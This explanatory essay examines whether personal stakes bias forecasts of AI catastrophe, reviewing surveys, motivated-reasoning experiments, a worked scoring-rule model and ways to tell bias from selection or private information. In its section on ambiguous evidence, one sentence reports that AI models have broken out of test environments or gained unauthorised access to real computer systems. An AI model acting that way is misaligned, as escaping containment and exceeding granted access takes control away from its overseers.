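# Motivated reasoning in forecasts of AI risk, and how accuracy incentives and shared information affect it

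## Who has a stake in forecasts of AI risk, and what motivated reasoning is

Motivated reasoning is forming or defending a belief partly because one wants it to be true, usually without noticing. Psychologists have studied it in arguments about many subjects, including capital punishment, climate change and video games. People who disagree about the dangers of AI now accuse one another of it, and many of them do have something to gain, because they work for companies that build AI, for organisations that warn about it, or in jobs that it may take over.

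For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), researchers asked AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments) how likely AI is to cause a global catastrophe by 2100. The survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The report defines a catastrophe as the death, within five years, of more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of that period, or more than 800 million people at today's population. The median expert put the chance at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

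An engineer at an AI company has reasons to want a low estimate of the risk. Her shares are worth more if customers and governments trust the product, and she would rather not believe she is helping to build something that may kill a great many people. A researcher at a safety organisation has built a career on the premise that the danger is serious, and a high estimate makes that work matter. A translator whose job AI may replace could want either, since a high estimate is a reason to slow AI down and a low one supports the comforting thought that the technology is overrated and the job is safe. None of these wishes is evidence about whether the catastrophe will happen.

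Each of them gives a probability forecast, a number for how likely the forecaster thinks an event is. One outcome seldom proves a forecast wrong, because events that a good forecaster gives a 10% chance should still happen about one time in ten. Judging forecasters therefore requires many questions that have reached resolution, the point at which the outcome is known and forecasts can be scored. The questions must also be worded exactly. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity a chance of between 0.08% and 1% by 2030. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which collected the judgments of 272 experts, used a much lower bar for "catastrophic", such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Its experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a chance above 10% of reaching that bar between 2025 and 2030.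 A reader who saw only the percentages might suspect one panel of alarmism or the other of complacency, when the two had answered different questions.

### What counts as motivated reasoning

The modern use of the term "motivated reasoning" goes back to the psychologist Ziva Kunda, who defined a motive in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) as "any wish, desire, or preference that concerns the outcome of a given reasoning task". She distinguished the wish to reach an accurate conclusion from the wish to reach a particular one, which she called a directional goal, and counted reasoning driven by either as motivated. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) point out in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* that most later writers keep the term for cases in which the directional goal outweighs the wish to be accurate. This narrower sense is the useful one for AI risk.

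Kunda argued that someone who wants to reach a conclusion tries to build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and accepts the conclusion only if the case holds up. But their search for material to build the case is biased. For example, a student who hopes to do well at university recalls past successes more readily than failures. She feels objective, and does not notice that she also knows enough to argue the opposite. She will still accept an unwelcome conclusion if the evidence for it is strong enough.

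Motivated reasoning differs from lying. An engineer who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10% but tells a reporter 1% knows what she believes and hides it. If her reasoning is motivated, she believes the 1%. Much of what people say in public about AI risk is also cheap talk, meaning that speakers give up nothing by saying it and may not believe it. Silence can also mislead. The blogger thezvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, claims that companies discourage current staff from talking about existential risk, mostly through cultural pressure, so published interviews come disproportionately from people who have left. If he is right, the public record may not reflect what employees think, even if they all reason without bias.

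Ignorance is also different from motivated reasoning. Someone who has never read an argument about AI risk may be very wrong, but there is no particular reason to expect her error to favor the conclusion that suits her, and she should accept correction in either direction.

Confirmation bias is harder to distinguish from motivated reasoning. It favours what a person already believes, whether or not she wants it to be true. A patient convinced that she has cancer may read every ache as a symptom, though she does not want to be right. A safety researcher who expects disaster and dreads it could be in the same position. But most people, on most subjects, want their beliefs to be true, so the two biases predict the same behaviour. Hutmacher and colleagues treat distinguishing them as one of the field's main unsolved problems.

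Expertise doesn't reliably protect against motivated reasoning either. Dan Kahan, who studies how people's group loyalties affect their reading of evidence, told Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that some researchers had found expert scientists skewing careful, deliberate evaluations of evidence toward the results they hoped for. He found this humbling, except for readers who see the bias only in people who disagree with them.

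### What each group stands to gain

A stake is whatever a forecaster gains or loses if a given view of AI risk is believed or proves true. A forecaster can gain from a view being believed but lose if it is true. For example, a safety organisation may raise more money if donors believe that catastrophe is likely, but its staff would die in the catastrophe along with everyone else. The staff therefore have a financial reason to favour a high forecast, but also a reason to favour a low one, because they hope to live long lives.

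The table lists the direction in which each group's interests could push its forecasts, but it is not evidence that those interests have biased anyone.

| Who | What they could gain or lose | Convenient view of AI's capability | Convenient view of AI's harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer at an AI company | Pay, shares, pride in the work | High, because a powerful product is worth more | Usually low, because it means fewer restrictions and an easier conscience; sometimes high, because danger suggests power |
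| Researcher at a safety organisation | Grants, employment, standing among colleagues | High | High for the career, low for personal peace of mind |
| Safety researcher inside an AI company | All of the above | High | Either |
| Worker whose job AI may replace | Wages, occupation, self-respect | Low, because the job then looks safe | High as an argument for slowing AI; low for reassurance |

The engineer's row shows why calling company staff "biased" is uninformative unless we specify what they are biased about. High forecasts of capability and low forecasts of harm both suit her, but the two are in tension. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert's chance of catastrophe by 2100 was five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. Someone who expects rapid progress and little danger needs a further belief to reconcile them, perhaps that her own company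 will keep its systems under control. Motivated reasoning is likely to affect that further belief.

Company leaders' forecasts are at the high end, at least on capability. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the vast majority of their panel's forecasts fell far short of the leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Either a financial interest or early access to unreleased systems would produce that gap, and the comparison cannot separate their effects.

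Some critics think AI companies benefit from alarm about the harm AI could do. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, describes three versions of this charge and argues against all of them. In the first, talk of extinction is advertising, because it implies that AI is capable enough to do office work. In the second, it draws attention away from present harms such as plagiarism. The third and most popular version is regulatory capture: if AI is too dangerous for most firms to handle, governments may let only a few large ones build it. Alexander answers that researchers with no company affiliation worry just as much, and that the company leaders who warn of the risk now were doing so before they had companies. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, was debating the risk in 2013, when he did not work in technology.

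That is good evidence against a plot, but weaker evidence against motivated reasoning, which needs no plot and can keep an old belief in place as well as create a new one. Some people do act against their financial interests, however. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, and Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he gave up his equity by leaving. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, staff had to stay six months before their stock vested and he left after four. He still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, and criticised both firms. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote of his colleagues' fears, in a post that Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* quotes.

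Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. So not all company staff play down the risk. But two outspoken people are a tiny and unusual sample, and their views don't show what the average employee thinks.

There is less evidence about workers facing automation. thezvi reproduces poll results in which 80% of American voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI would cause widespread job loss within five to ten years. Evidently, wishful thinking had not led most of them to dismiss the risk. But the poll covered voters in general, and a person can expect widespread job loss while believing her own job is safe.

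### The dispute over whose incentives distort

People who argue about AI risk in online forums have often discussed motivated reasoning. One long exchange was about Mechanize, a start-up whose founders openly want to speed up AI and have written against the case for AI doom. A critic called their arguments motivated reasoning, since the founders could become extremely rich if the company succeeds. One founder replied that he had held his views for years before he thought of starting a company. He added that if he were after money, he could have kept quiet and spent the time on the business. He also thought that people overestimate how much money influences beliefs and underestimate the influence of friends' opinions.

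Others made the same charge against people who warn of AI risk. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit whose leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argue that superhuman AI would very probably kill everyone. Critics said that if the two men announced that the risk was small, donations would stop and they would have trouble finding other work that used their skills. Critics also cited a salary of $600,000 a year for Yudkowsky. Defenders answered that both men could earn as much in other work. Yudkowsky said that he had received a one-time gift partly so that he would feel free to change his mind, and that he had twice publicly changed the institute's mission without losing his job.

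Both defences work better against an accusation of dishonesty than against one of self-deception. People can make real sacrifices to keep believing something central to how they see themselves, and someone who held a view before money was involved may still hold it because of the money.

A third group of commenters objected to this whole style of argument because it can be used against either side, and so explains neither side's forecast. People can claim that safety researchers exaggerate the risk because their jobs depend on AI being dangerous, or that developers minimise it because their profits depend on AI being safe. Similar claims could be made about nuclear war or climate change.

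This objection seems right but incomplete. A salary shows that a forecaster has a motive, but not whether or how much it changed the forecast, and people may also have chosen the job because of the belief. Still, although anyone can make the accusation, the biases need not be equal and cancel out. A founder's shares could be worth vastly more than a nonprofit salary that other employers would match, so the financial stakes look unequal. But money may not matter most. Hutmacher and colleagues consider how central a belief is to a person's identity the best general guide to how strongly she will defend it, though they note that researchers have yet to test whether this covers every case. By that measure, someone who has spent twenty years either warning of extinction or building the technology has a great deal to lose.

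### Why AI risk leaves room for bias

Motivated reasoning seems to be most common where information is ambiguous and easy to distort, according to the research that Hutmacher and colleagues review. Evidence about AI catastrophe is highly ambiguous. No such catastrophe has happened, so forecasters have no past frequency to start from and must reason from theory, analogy and smaller events whose relevance is disputed. For example, Mint notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed incidents in which their models broke out of test environments or gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. One reader can see such an incident as an early warning of losing control of AI, while another sees a fault that engineers found and will fix, without either ignoring any of the facts.

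The range of expert opinion is correspondingly wide. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one group of forecasters put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe (human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse) by 2100 at 20% and another at 0.12%. This gap of more than 150 times suggests that the shared evidence constrains the answer very little, leaving more room for temperament, training and interest to influence forecasts, but the gap does not prove that anyone is biased.

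People usually give up flattering beliefs that experience keeps contradicting. An amateur who thinks he is a gifted sprinter, for example, learns otherwise at his first race. Forecasters of AI catastrophe also lack this kind of feedback. *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, had forecasts from 76 people, which combined to give 2%. It is due to resolve on 1 July 2100, when someone who was 30 when it opened would be 105 or 106.

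Questions about smaller disasters resolve sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, which experts and superforecasters both think is more likely than not by 2050. If one occurs, forecasters will learn how well they judged that question, but they will again have to interpret how much it should change their estimate of a catastrophe millions of times deadlier.

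## How a personal stake can change a belief

An engineer at an AI company who wants the danger to be small still needs reasons for a low risk estimate that seem sound to her. Her wish can affect what she reads, how carefully she checks it, when she stops checking, what she remembers and the estimate she writes down.

### Where a wish can enter a forecast

A forecaster who reads her colleagues' rebuttals of the case for catastrophe, but never the case itself, can judge everything she reads fairly and still end up with a biased forecast. People sometimes avoid information in this way even when their health depends on it. *Motivated Risk Assessments* (Islam, 2021) cites work by Oster and colleagues on Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited illness. They argued that people at risk avoid the test so that they can stay optimistic.

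She can also hold unwelcome evidence to a higher standard. When a survey of experts gives a high chance of catastrophe, she asks who paid for it and how many people declined to answer, but she may ask neither question when a survey gives a low chance. Barron, Becker and Huck (2025), in *Motivated political reasoning*, describe the same habit among voters and cite an experiment in which Thaler found that people trust news more when it agrees with their party.

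Uneven checking also affects when she stops working on the estimate, even if she is honest throughout. Suppose her first rough calculation gives 10%. That seems high, so she looks for a mistake, finds one, and gets 4%. She stops there because 4% seems about right. The mistake may have been real, but if the first answer had been 4%, she would not have looked for one, and she would have missed any mistake that made the number too low.

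People can fail to notice that their belief has changed, and so see no need to justify the change, partly because they misremember what they believed before. In an experiment on the risk of visiting cafés during COVID-19, Islam found that people with a larger reward for going remembered their original estimate of the risk as lower than it had been.

A stake can change what people predict more than it changes how likely they think an event is. In *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, Park, Windschitl and colleagues led participants to prefer one contestant in a basketball game or an endurance race, then showed them most of the contest. They asked some participants who would win and others who was more likely to win. The two questions should have the same answer, and both offered the same two options, but people picked the contestant they preferred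 more often when asked who would win. The researchers think people treat a request for a prediction as permission to follow a hunch. They also mention a study of oil exploration in which many industry experts predicted that a well would succeed while putting its chance of success below 30%.

An engineer will probably show more wishful thinking when an interviewer asks her "Will AI cause a catastrophe?" than when she gives a probability in a survey. Most serious surveys of AI risk use probability questions, which should limit the problem but not remove it.

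### Why a false belief can be worth having

Economists explain motivated reasoning by assuming that a belief can benefit or harm the person who holds it, apart from whether it is true. *Risk-Taking under Limited Liability and Moral Hazard* (Bosch-Rosa, Gietl and Heinemann, 2023) distinguishes two such benefits that earlier theorists proposed.

One way a personal stake can change a belief is through pleasant anticipation, which is central to Brunnermeier and Parker's 2005 theory. People enjoy looking forward to good things and suffer when they expect bad ones, so an optimistic belief makes life better today, even if it is wrong. The harm comes later, when the optimist acts on it. A man who is sure that his shares will soar enjoys the thought for years but saves too little for his old age. Brunnermeier and Parker called the beliefs that best balance the enjoyment against the harm "incorrect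 but optimal".

The other benefit is a good opinion of oneself. Bénabou and Tirole (2011) argued that people want to see themselves as moral and look for excuses when their actions conflict with this view. Believing that an action is harmless gives them a good excuse for it.

If either account is right, people will deceive themselves most when their errors harm them least. Forecasts of AI catastrophe seem to be such a case. An engineer's error has almost no effect on whether the catastrophe happens, and she may not live to learn whether she was right. If her forecast affects what her company builds, most of the harm from an error falls on other people.

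### A worked illustration

A small model makes the trade-off concrete. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and not an estimate of anyone's actual bias.

Suppose the evidence supports a probability *q* of catastrophe, and the engineer states a probability *r*. Let *b* be her stake in a low number, and *c* the inner cost of self-deception, meaning the discomfort of straying from the evidence. Let *a* be the size of an accuracy incentive, a payment that grows as her stated forecast turns out closer to the truth. She chooses the *r* that minimises

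b·r + (c + a)(r − q)²

The term *b·r* means that higher numbers are more unpleasant for her. Because the second term is squared, small departures from the evidence cost her very little and large ones cost a lot. Setting the derivative, b + 2(c + a)(r − q), equal to zero gives

r = q − b / (2(c + a))

Let *q* = 0.10, *b* = 0.12 and *c* = 1. Without a payment, *r* = 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.04, so she states 4% although the evidence supports 10%. With a payment of *a* = 2, *r* = 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08, so she states 8%. The table gives her total cost for several possible answers.

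| Stated forecast | Total cost without payment | Total cost with *a* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0120 | 0.0120 |
| 8% | 0.0100 | 0.0108 (lowest) |
| 4% | 0.0084 (lowest) | 0.0156 |
| 0% | 0.0100 | 0.0300 |

Without payment, moving from 10% to 8% spares her 0.0024 in unpleasantness and adds only 0.0004 in inner cost. Each further two-point step spares her the same amount but adds more inner cost than the last, and below 4% the added inner cost exceeds the unpleasantness avoided. In this model, any stake, however small, therefore produces some bias, and no finite payment removes all of it.

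A safety researcher with an equally strong stake in a high estimate (*b* = −0.12) would state 16% without payment and 12% with it. Given the same evidence, her estimate and the engineer's would differ by 12 percentage points without payment and 4 with it.

In practice, nobody can pay the engineer for being close to *q*, because people can observe only whether the catastrophe happens. A scoring rule, which is a formula that turns a probability forecast and the outcome into a score, solves this problem. Suppose she pays a penalty of a(r − x)², where *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the event has probability *q*, her average penalty is a(r − q)² + a·q(1 − q). The second term doesn't depend on *r*, so she does best by stating *q*. A scoring rule is called proper if honest reporting gives the best expected score.

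The model's most serious problem is that it assumes the engineer knows *q* and deliberately chooses how far to move her answer away from it. If she has instead deceived herself, she believes 4%, expects 4% to earn the best score, and has no reason to change it for money. A payment could then help only by making her read more widely, or check the evidence more evenly, before she settles on a number.

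The model has other limitations. It keeps *c* fixed, although departing from the evidence is presumably easier when the evidence is unclear. It includes only one stake, but a real safety researcher may want both to win a grant and to live a long time. It leaves out her colleagues' opinions, which may influence her more than her salary does. For rare events it can produce a negative probability. With *q* = 0.05 and no payment, she would state −1%, so her estimate has to be given a minimum of zero. The model also assumes that she expects to collect the payment, which she may not if the question resolves in 2100.

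### Experiments that gave people a stake

To find out whether a stake changes beliefs, researchers have to assign the stake themselves. Otherwise, people with the stake may differ from everyone else in ways that explain their beliefs.

Islam's café experiment took place in southern Sweden in March and April 2021, when COVID-19 was spreading but cafés were open. Islam recruited 434 young adults and randomly gave each a local café voucher worth about $12 or about $2. They rated the danger of visiting a café before they heard about the voucher and again 15 days later, after it had expired. Those who decided to use the voucher also answered a survey just before using it.

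People with the large voucher were 40 percentage points more likely to use it, and 13 points more likely to visit any café. They also rated cafés as less dangerous at the end of the study than at the start, even though infections rose in between. People with the small voucher rated cafés as more dangerous at the end, as one would expect. The groups' final ratings differed by about 0.24 standard deviations, which is small by the usual conventions.

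The timing of the drop in perceived risk matters more than its size. Among people who used the voucher, the drop came before they went to the café, so a pleasant and uneventful visit cannot have caused it. People with the large voucher also did not report following more news or looking up more about the virus. Islam concludes that people lowered their estimates to justify going. The evidence on timing comes only from people who had chosen to go, but the comparison between the two voucher groups includes everyone.

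Participants mainly changed their estimates of the risk they posed to others, which is harder to judge than the risk to oneself. The effect was large among the more altruistic participants, but small and not statistically significant among the less altruistic ones. The self-image account predicts this difference, since someone who doesn't mind endangering strangers doesn't need an excuse. Islam also gave randomly chosen participants true information about the long-term effects of COVID-19 and its danger to older people. This information seemed to raise their estimates of the risk, but there was no evidence that it made people with the large voucher less likely to play the risk down.

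Bosch-Rosa and colleagues tested the role of conscience more directly, with 286 people in a Berlin laboratory. In each round, participants received €8 and chose how much of it to invest. A successful investment earned 75% of the amount invested. Before choosing, participants saw a grid of 400 red and blue dots for eight seconds, and the investment succeeded if more of the dots were red. They didn't have time to count the dots, so they had to rely on an impression when they stated the chance of success and decided how much to invest.

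The researchers then changed who paid when an investment failed. In the baseline, investors bore the whole loss. In another version, they lost a quarter of what they had invested, and a stranger in the room lost the other three quarters. Both versions showed the same numbers of red dots in different arrangements, so the researchers could compare how the same person judged equivalent evidence.

When a stranger would bear most of the loss, investors put the chance of success about 4 percentage points higher and invested about 13 percentage points more of their €8. Some of the extra investment was self-interest, because they would lose less if the investment failed. The researchers estimated that about a third of it came from the more optimistic beliefs, assuming that the dots affected investment only by changing beliefs.

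A third version tested whether the optimism came from guilt or from having less to lose. Investors again lost only a quarter of a failed investment, but nobody else lost anything. Their beliefs did not differ statistically from those in the baseline, so people became optimistic because they might hurt someone, not because they had less to lose. This comparison rests on only 54 investors.

There is also some evidence that the investors believed what they stated. The researchers offered them similar investments with known odds, which left no room for optimism about the odds. Investors then put in about 2 percentage points less when a stranger would share the loss than when nobody would, as one would expect of considerate people. With the dots, they put in nearly 5 points more when a stranger would share the loss. Investors who knew the real odds and misstated their beliefs only as an excuse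 would have had no reason to do this. The researchers had not expected this result and would like it to be replicated. They also note that participants stated beliefs and chose investments on the same screen, so it is unclear how one affected the other.

Clear evidence also limits self-deception. With 215 red dots, a narrow majority, the average stated chance of success rose from 59% in the baseline to 68% when a stranger shared the loss. With 120 or 280 red dots, when the answer was fairly obvious, the average changed by about one percentage point or less. In the model, *c* is high when anyone can see the answer. The evidence about AI catastrophe is much more like the grid with 215 red dots, where the answer was hard to see.

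A motive can still shift beliefs closer to the truth. Half the investments in this experiment succeeded. In the baseline, investors put the chance of success at 45% on average, which was slightly too low. When a stranger shared the loss, they put it at 50%, which was almost exactly right. Their motive had nothing to do with accuracy, but it happened to make their estimates more accurate on average. So even if we could prove that an engineer's low forecast is motivated, that would not prove it is too low.

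The experiment does not support the idea that people are optimistic because it is pleasant to look forward to good things. But *Motivated Optimism and Workplace Risk* (Orhun, Cohn and Raymond, 2024) did find support for it among people working from home during the pandemic, whose employers or governments had set dates for their return. Workers became more optimistic about the risk of infection at work as the date approached. Cohn adds in a summary that the difference was larger among people who were more likely to become severely ill if infected. These people had the most reason to be afraid, but they also had the most to lose by being wrong. The researchers did not assign the return dates, so this is weaker evidence of cause than a randomized experiment would provide.

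### Insiders who bet on their own optimism

These experiments used small stakes over short periods. The closest case to a career stake comes from finance. In the years before the 2008 crisis, banks bundled mortgages into securities and sold them to investors (securitisation). When house prices fell, many of the securities lost most of their value. People have argued ever since about whether the staff who made and traded them knew this was coming.

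Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, looked at what these people did with their own homes. They took names of mid-level managers from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference and traced their home purchases and sales in public records. They compared the managers with lawyers outside property law and with financial analysts who covered companies other than housebuilders. The analysts were a useful comparison because they worked for similar firms and probably also received large bonuses in the boom.

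The managers bought more property between 2004 and 2006, with many getting second homes or moving to more expensive ones. If they had known that a crash was coming, they should have sold property in those years, or at least not bought more. Their housing investments did significantly worse than those of the comparison groups, and from 2007 to 2009 they sold many of the homes they had bought in the boom. Managers at firms whose share prices did badly in the crisis did particularly badly.

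This is good evidence that the managers were sincere, since few people lose their own money to keep up a pretence. It is much weaker evidence that their jobs caused their optimism, because people who were already enthusiastic about property may have been more likely to go into mortgage finance. Cheng and colleagues also accept that someone who reasoned perfectly from the information available might have missed the bubble. They could not see everything the managers owned, so some managers may have protected themselves by betting against housing elsewhere. Lawsuits have also turned up emails in which people in the business called the securities garbage, so at least some staff doubted the product, whatever they thought about house prices in general.

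The securitisation managers had better information than the public and their own money at risk, and they were still wrong. Their case is most useful as a warning against assuming that insiders are right for those reasons. AI company staff may say, and may well believe, that they would hardly hold shares in the company or raise children if they expected a disaster, but they could still be wrong about the risk.

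### Experiments that found no distortion

Other researchers gave people a financial reason to distort their beliefs and found that people did not distort them. Barron and colleagues surveyed 1,863 Americans in January 2020 about six contested subjects, including migration, abortion and animal welfare. Participants rated how likely factual claims were to be true, such as that animals feel less pain than humans. For each subject, they also divided $3 between themselves and a charity, knowing that the researchers would carry out one of the six decisions.

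The researchers asked 385 participants about their beliefs before revealing that there would be a charity question. Another 377 saw the charity question on the same screen as the belief questions. This second group had a reason to adjust their beliefs, because someone who decides that animals feel little pain can keep the $3 without feeling guilty. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups in beliefs, moral views or the amounts they gave.

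The same survey found that a different motive did affect beliefs. Some participants answered questions about their moral values before rating the factual claims, while others only rated the claims. The values questions contained no new facts, but they widened the gap between left-wing and right-wing participants' beliefs by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, from about 0.27 points without them. This suggests that wanting to be consistent with one's politics can change beliefs even when a payment of a couple of dollars does not. The result is somewhat less secure because the researchers had not specified this exact analysis in advance.

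Stoetzer and Zimmermann (2024), in *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial*, ran a larger test with 4,000 American adults. The journal reviewed and accepted their plan before they collected any data, so they could publish whatever they found. This makes their result more trustworthy than most, because researchers and journals often don't publish null results.

The researchers told about 800 people that $20 would go to a climate charity unless they chose to take the money for themselves. About 800 others could only divide $20 between two climate charities. Everyone then guessed how many climate scientists out of 100 doubt that human activity is the main cause of recent warming, and could earn up to $4 for accuracy. The researchers carried out these payments for one participant in ten. If people want an excuse for taking money from a climate charity, the first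 group should have guessed a higher number than the second.

Contrary to what was expected, the group that could take the money guessed slightly fewer, an average of 33 compared with 36 in the other group. The difference was 2.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 points lower to 0.8 points higher. A lack of temptation doesn't explain this result, since 41% took the $20.

The researchers tested with other participants whether the same temptation made people seek out convenient information. They offered a choice between an accurate video about climate change and one that visibly played it down. Half of those who could take the money chose the slanted video, the same share as among those who could not. People who knew in advance that the slanted video would be available did not take the money significantly more often.

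The interval is consistent with only a small average distortion. If the people who left the money with the charity were unaffected, an average shift of 0.8 points would mean a shift of about 2 points among those who took it. But leaving the money may also have affected people's guesses. Someone who has just given up $20 for the climate may feel more committed to the cause, and so guess that fewer scientists have doubts. In an unplanned analysis, Stoetzer and Zimmermann found some sign of this among people whose guesses were already low. The two effects could have partly cancelled out. Barron and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their own null result, since some participants may have played down a cause to save money while others talked it up to feel good about giving.

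### Why the findings conflict

Barron and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments and concluded that motivated reasoning tends to come from self-image and deeply held values, and often does not come from money. In several of the studies they cite, people earned more if one state of the world was true than if another was, and this did not bias how they interpreted evidence. The Berlin experiment fits this pattern, because investors became optimistic only when their losses could hurt someone.

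But the pattern does not explain why participants made no excuses for taking $20 from a climate charity, which ought to trouble the conscience at least as much as risking a stranger's few euros. Perhaps they saw nothing wrong with it. Stoetzer and Zimmermann suggest that if most people consider it acceptable to harm the climate a little, they don't need to deny climate change to do it.

Another difference is how settled people's opinions were. Participants had no earlier views about a grid of dots, and few people in early 2021 had thought for long about the danger of a particular café. But most Americans have heard about climate change for decades, and the participants' guesses already differed by party, with Republicans guessing 13 points higher than Democrats. A single temptation may be too weak to shift a belief like that, particularly if people hold it as part of their political identity.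 The beliefs also differed in how directly they excused the act, since believing that a café is safe is a more direct excuse for going there than believing that scientists disagree is for keeping $20.

How researchers ask about a belief may also matter. Park and colleagues note that earlier experiments reliably found wishful thinking in outright predictions, but often found no significant effect on judgments of likelihood. The Berlin investors gave likelihoods and still showed a bias, so the way the question is asked cannot be the whole explanation.

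People who work on AI face some of the conditions that produced bias in the experiments and some that did not. Their question is ambiguous, their work could harm others, and their beliefs about the risk bear directly on whether that work is justified. But those who have argued about AI risk for a decade have settled opinions, which a new share grant might not change, although their jobs may have helped form those opinions. The experiments cannot show how much a career matters, since even the longest lasted about two weeks. Over many years, reading slightly selectively and checking unwelcome evidence slightly more harshly could add up to a large bias. The added bias might also be very small, if people adjust their beliefs when they take a job and rarely change them afterwards.

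The effects are small, which is a reason for caution. The Berlin investors' beliefs moved by 3 to 4 percentage points on average across the versions in which strangers bore losses, less than the six points in the worked illustration. Either stakes in real careers are far more powerful than any that researchers have created, or most of the gap between forecasts of existential catastrophe at 20% and at 0.12% has some other cause.

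## How to tell motivated reasoning from other causes of disagreement

Suppose a survey finds that engineers at AI companies put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2%, while machine-learning researchers elsewhere put it at 10%. Several causes could produce this gap. People often say that the engineers believe what suits them, but the companies may also have hired people who already thought the risk was low, the engineers may know something that outsiders don't, or they may privately think 10% and say 2%. Motivated reasoning could also affect the outsiders' estimate, since some of them may have built careers on warning about AI.

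### Four explanations for one gap

Selection happens when people choose jobs that fit beliefs they already hold, or when employers choose people who hold those beliefs. For example, a company might hire fifty engineers from a pool of a thousand, half of whom put the risk at 2% and half at 18%. If all fifty come from the 2% half because the others don't want to work there, a survey would find an average of 2% inside the company and just over 10% among the remaining engineers, even though nobody changed their mind.

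The blog post *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* describes a similar case. The true risk is 10%, people's beliefs about it vary at random, and the company hires those who think the risk is low enough to accept. All the employees then sincerely support a gamble they would reject if they knew the true risk. This selection can happen without anyone planning it, because an interviewer who never mentions risk may still favour candidates who seem a good "culture fit", and those candidates may worry less.

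Departures have the same effect. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic over the danger, the average worry among the remaining staff presumably fell a little. A commenter on the post, who writes as an OpenAI employee, guesses that "selective hiring is very real" there. According to the commenter, many people who worry about extinction refuse to join, and those who care a lot often become stressed and leave, but the company rarely fires anyone for being worried. This is one person's impression. Safety organisations probably select in the opposite direction, since someone who thinks the danger is negligible has little reason to apply.

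Different information could raise or lower the engineers' estimates. They may have seen an unreleased system behave better in tests than outsiders would expect, or much worse. They may also know less than outsiders assume. The same post describes a hypothetical company where recognising the risk requires knowing three facts, but three teams that seldom talk to one another each know a different one. The OpenAI commenter agrees that teams in large companies don't talk much, but doubts that this explains why so few colleagues are worried.

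If the gap comes from insincere answers, the engineers believe 10% but say 2%. They may not want to embarrass their employer, or they may be using the survey to show loyalty. Anonymity removes the first reason but not necessarily the second.

If motivated belief explains the gap, the engineers really believe their 2% estimate, but would believe a higher one if their jobs didn't make a low one attractive. This is hard to establish because nobody can observe what the same engineer would have believed in a different job.

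### What experiments could separate them

Researchers could run experiments that give some people a stake by lottery, pay for accurate answers, or give everyone the same facts. The table's lottery column describes the gap between people who win the stake and people who don't. The other two columns describe what happens to the existing gap between engineers and outsiders.

| Explanation | Stake assigned by lottery | Payment for accuracy | Same facts for everyone |
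|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | No gap appears | Gap stays | Gap mostly stays |
| Different information | No gap appears | Gap stays | Gap closes |
| Cheap talk | Gap appears | Gap closes | Gap stays |
| Motivated belief | Gap appears | Gap stays or narrows | Gap narrows less than the facts warrant |

Researchers might use a lottery to give half of a group of volunteers shares in an AI company. Before the draw, the two halves have the same beliefs and information on average, so neither selection nor different information can explain a later difference in their answers. Cheap talk and motivated belief both predict that the new shareholders will give lower estimates of the risk, so the lottery can't distinguish a change in what people believe from a change only in what they say.

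In *What Shapes Political Information Processing*, Merola reports that scholars now mostly agree that a convincing test has to manipulate the motive itself. She argues that nobody has yet done this cleanly for political beliefs. One difficulty is that researchers can hand out vouchers or shares, but not party loyalties or careers. Assigning stakes by lottery can also only show that a stake can create a gap in beliefs, so the gap between the engineers and other people might still come from who gets hired.

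Paying for accuracy should have little effect on engineers whom the company selected for their beliefs, because they already say what they think. The same is true of engineers who disagree because they have different information, unless the money prompts one group to look up what the other knows. Engineers who believe 10% but say 2% out of loyalty or for good publicity should move to 10% if the payment is worth more to them than the loyalty or publicity.

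Paying for accuracy changes a self-deceived engineer's 2% risk estimate only if it makes her examine the evidence more carefully. So if forecasts still differ when people are paid for accuracy, the cause could be selection, different information or motivated belief. If the difference disappears, that suggests some people had been giving forecasts they didn't believe, although more careful thinking could also explain it. Economists have tried to separate these causes in an experiment on inflation forecasts.

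If engineers and outsiders disagree because they have different information, sharing facts should close the gap, provided that the facts include what the engineers knew and the outsiders believe them. If the engineers are not reporting their real estimates, sharing facts should not change what they say, because they already had the facts. If people who already thought the risk was low were more likely to become engineers, the engineers will usually still have a lower estimate after seeing the same facts, though enough strong evidence would bring the groups together.

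Engineers who engage in motivated reasoning should respond too weakly to unwelcome facts. *Motivated Reasoning and Democratic Accountability* (Little, Schnakenberg and Turner, 2022) models voters who respond this way. Voters in the model who want different things come to believe different things, and their beliefs about a politician depend less on the politician's performance. But selected engineers can also seem to respond weakly, so selection and motivated belief are hard to distinguish in this column.

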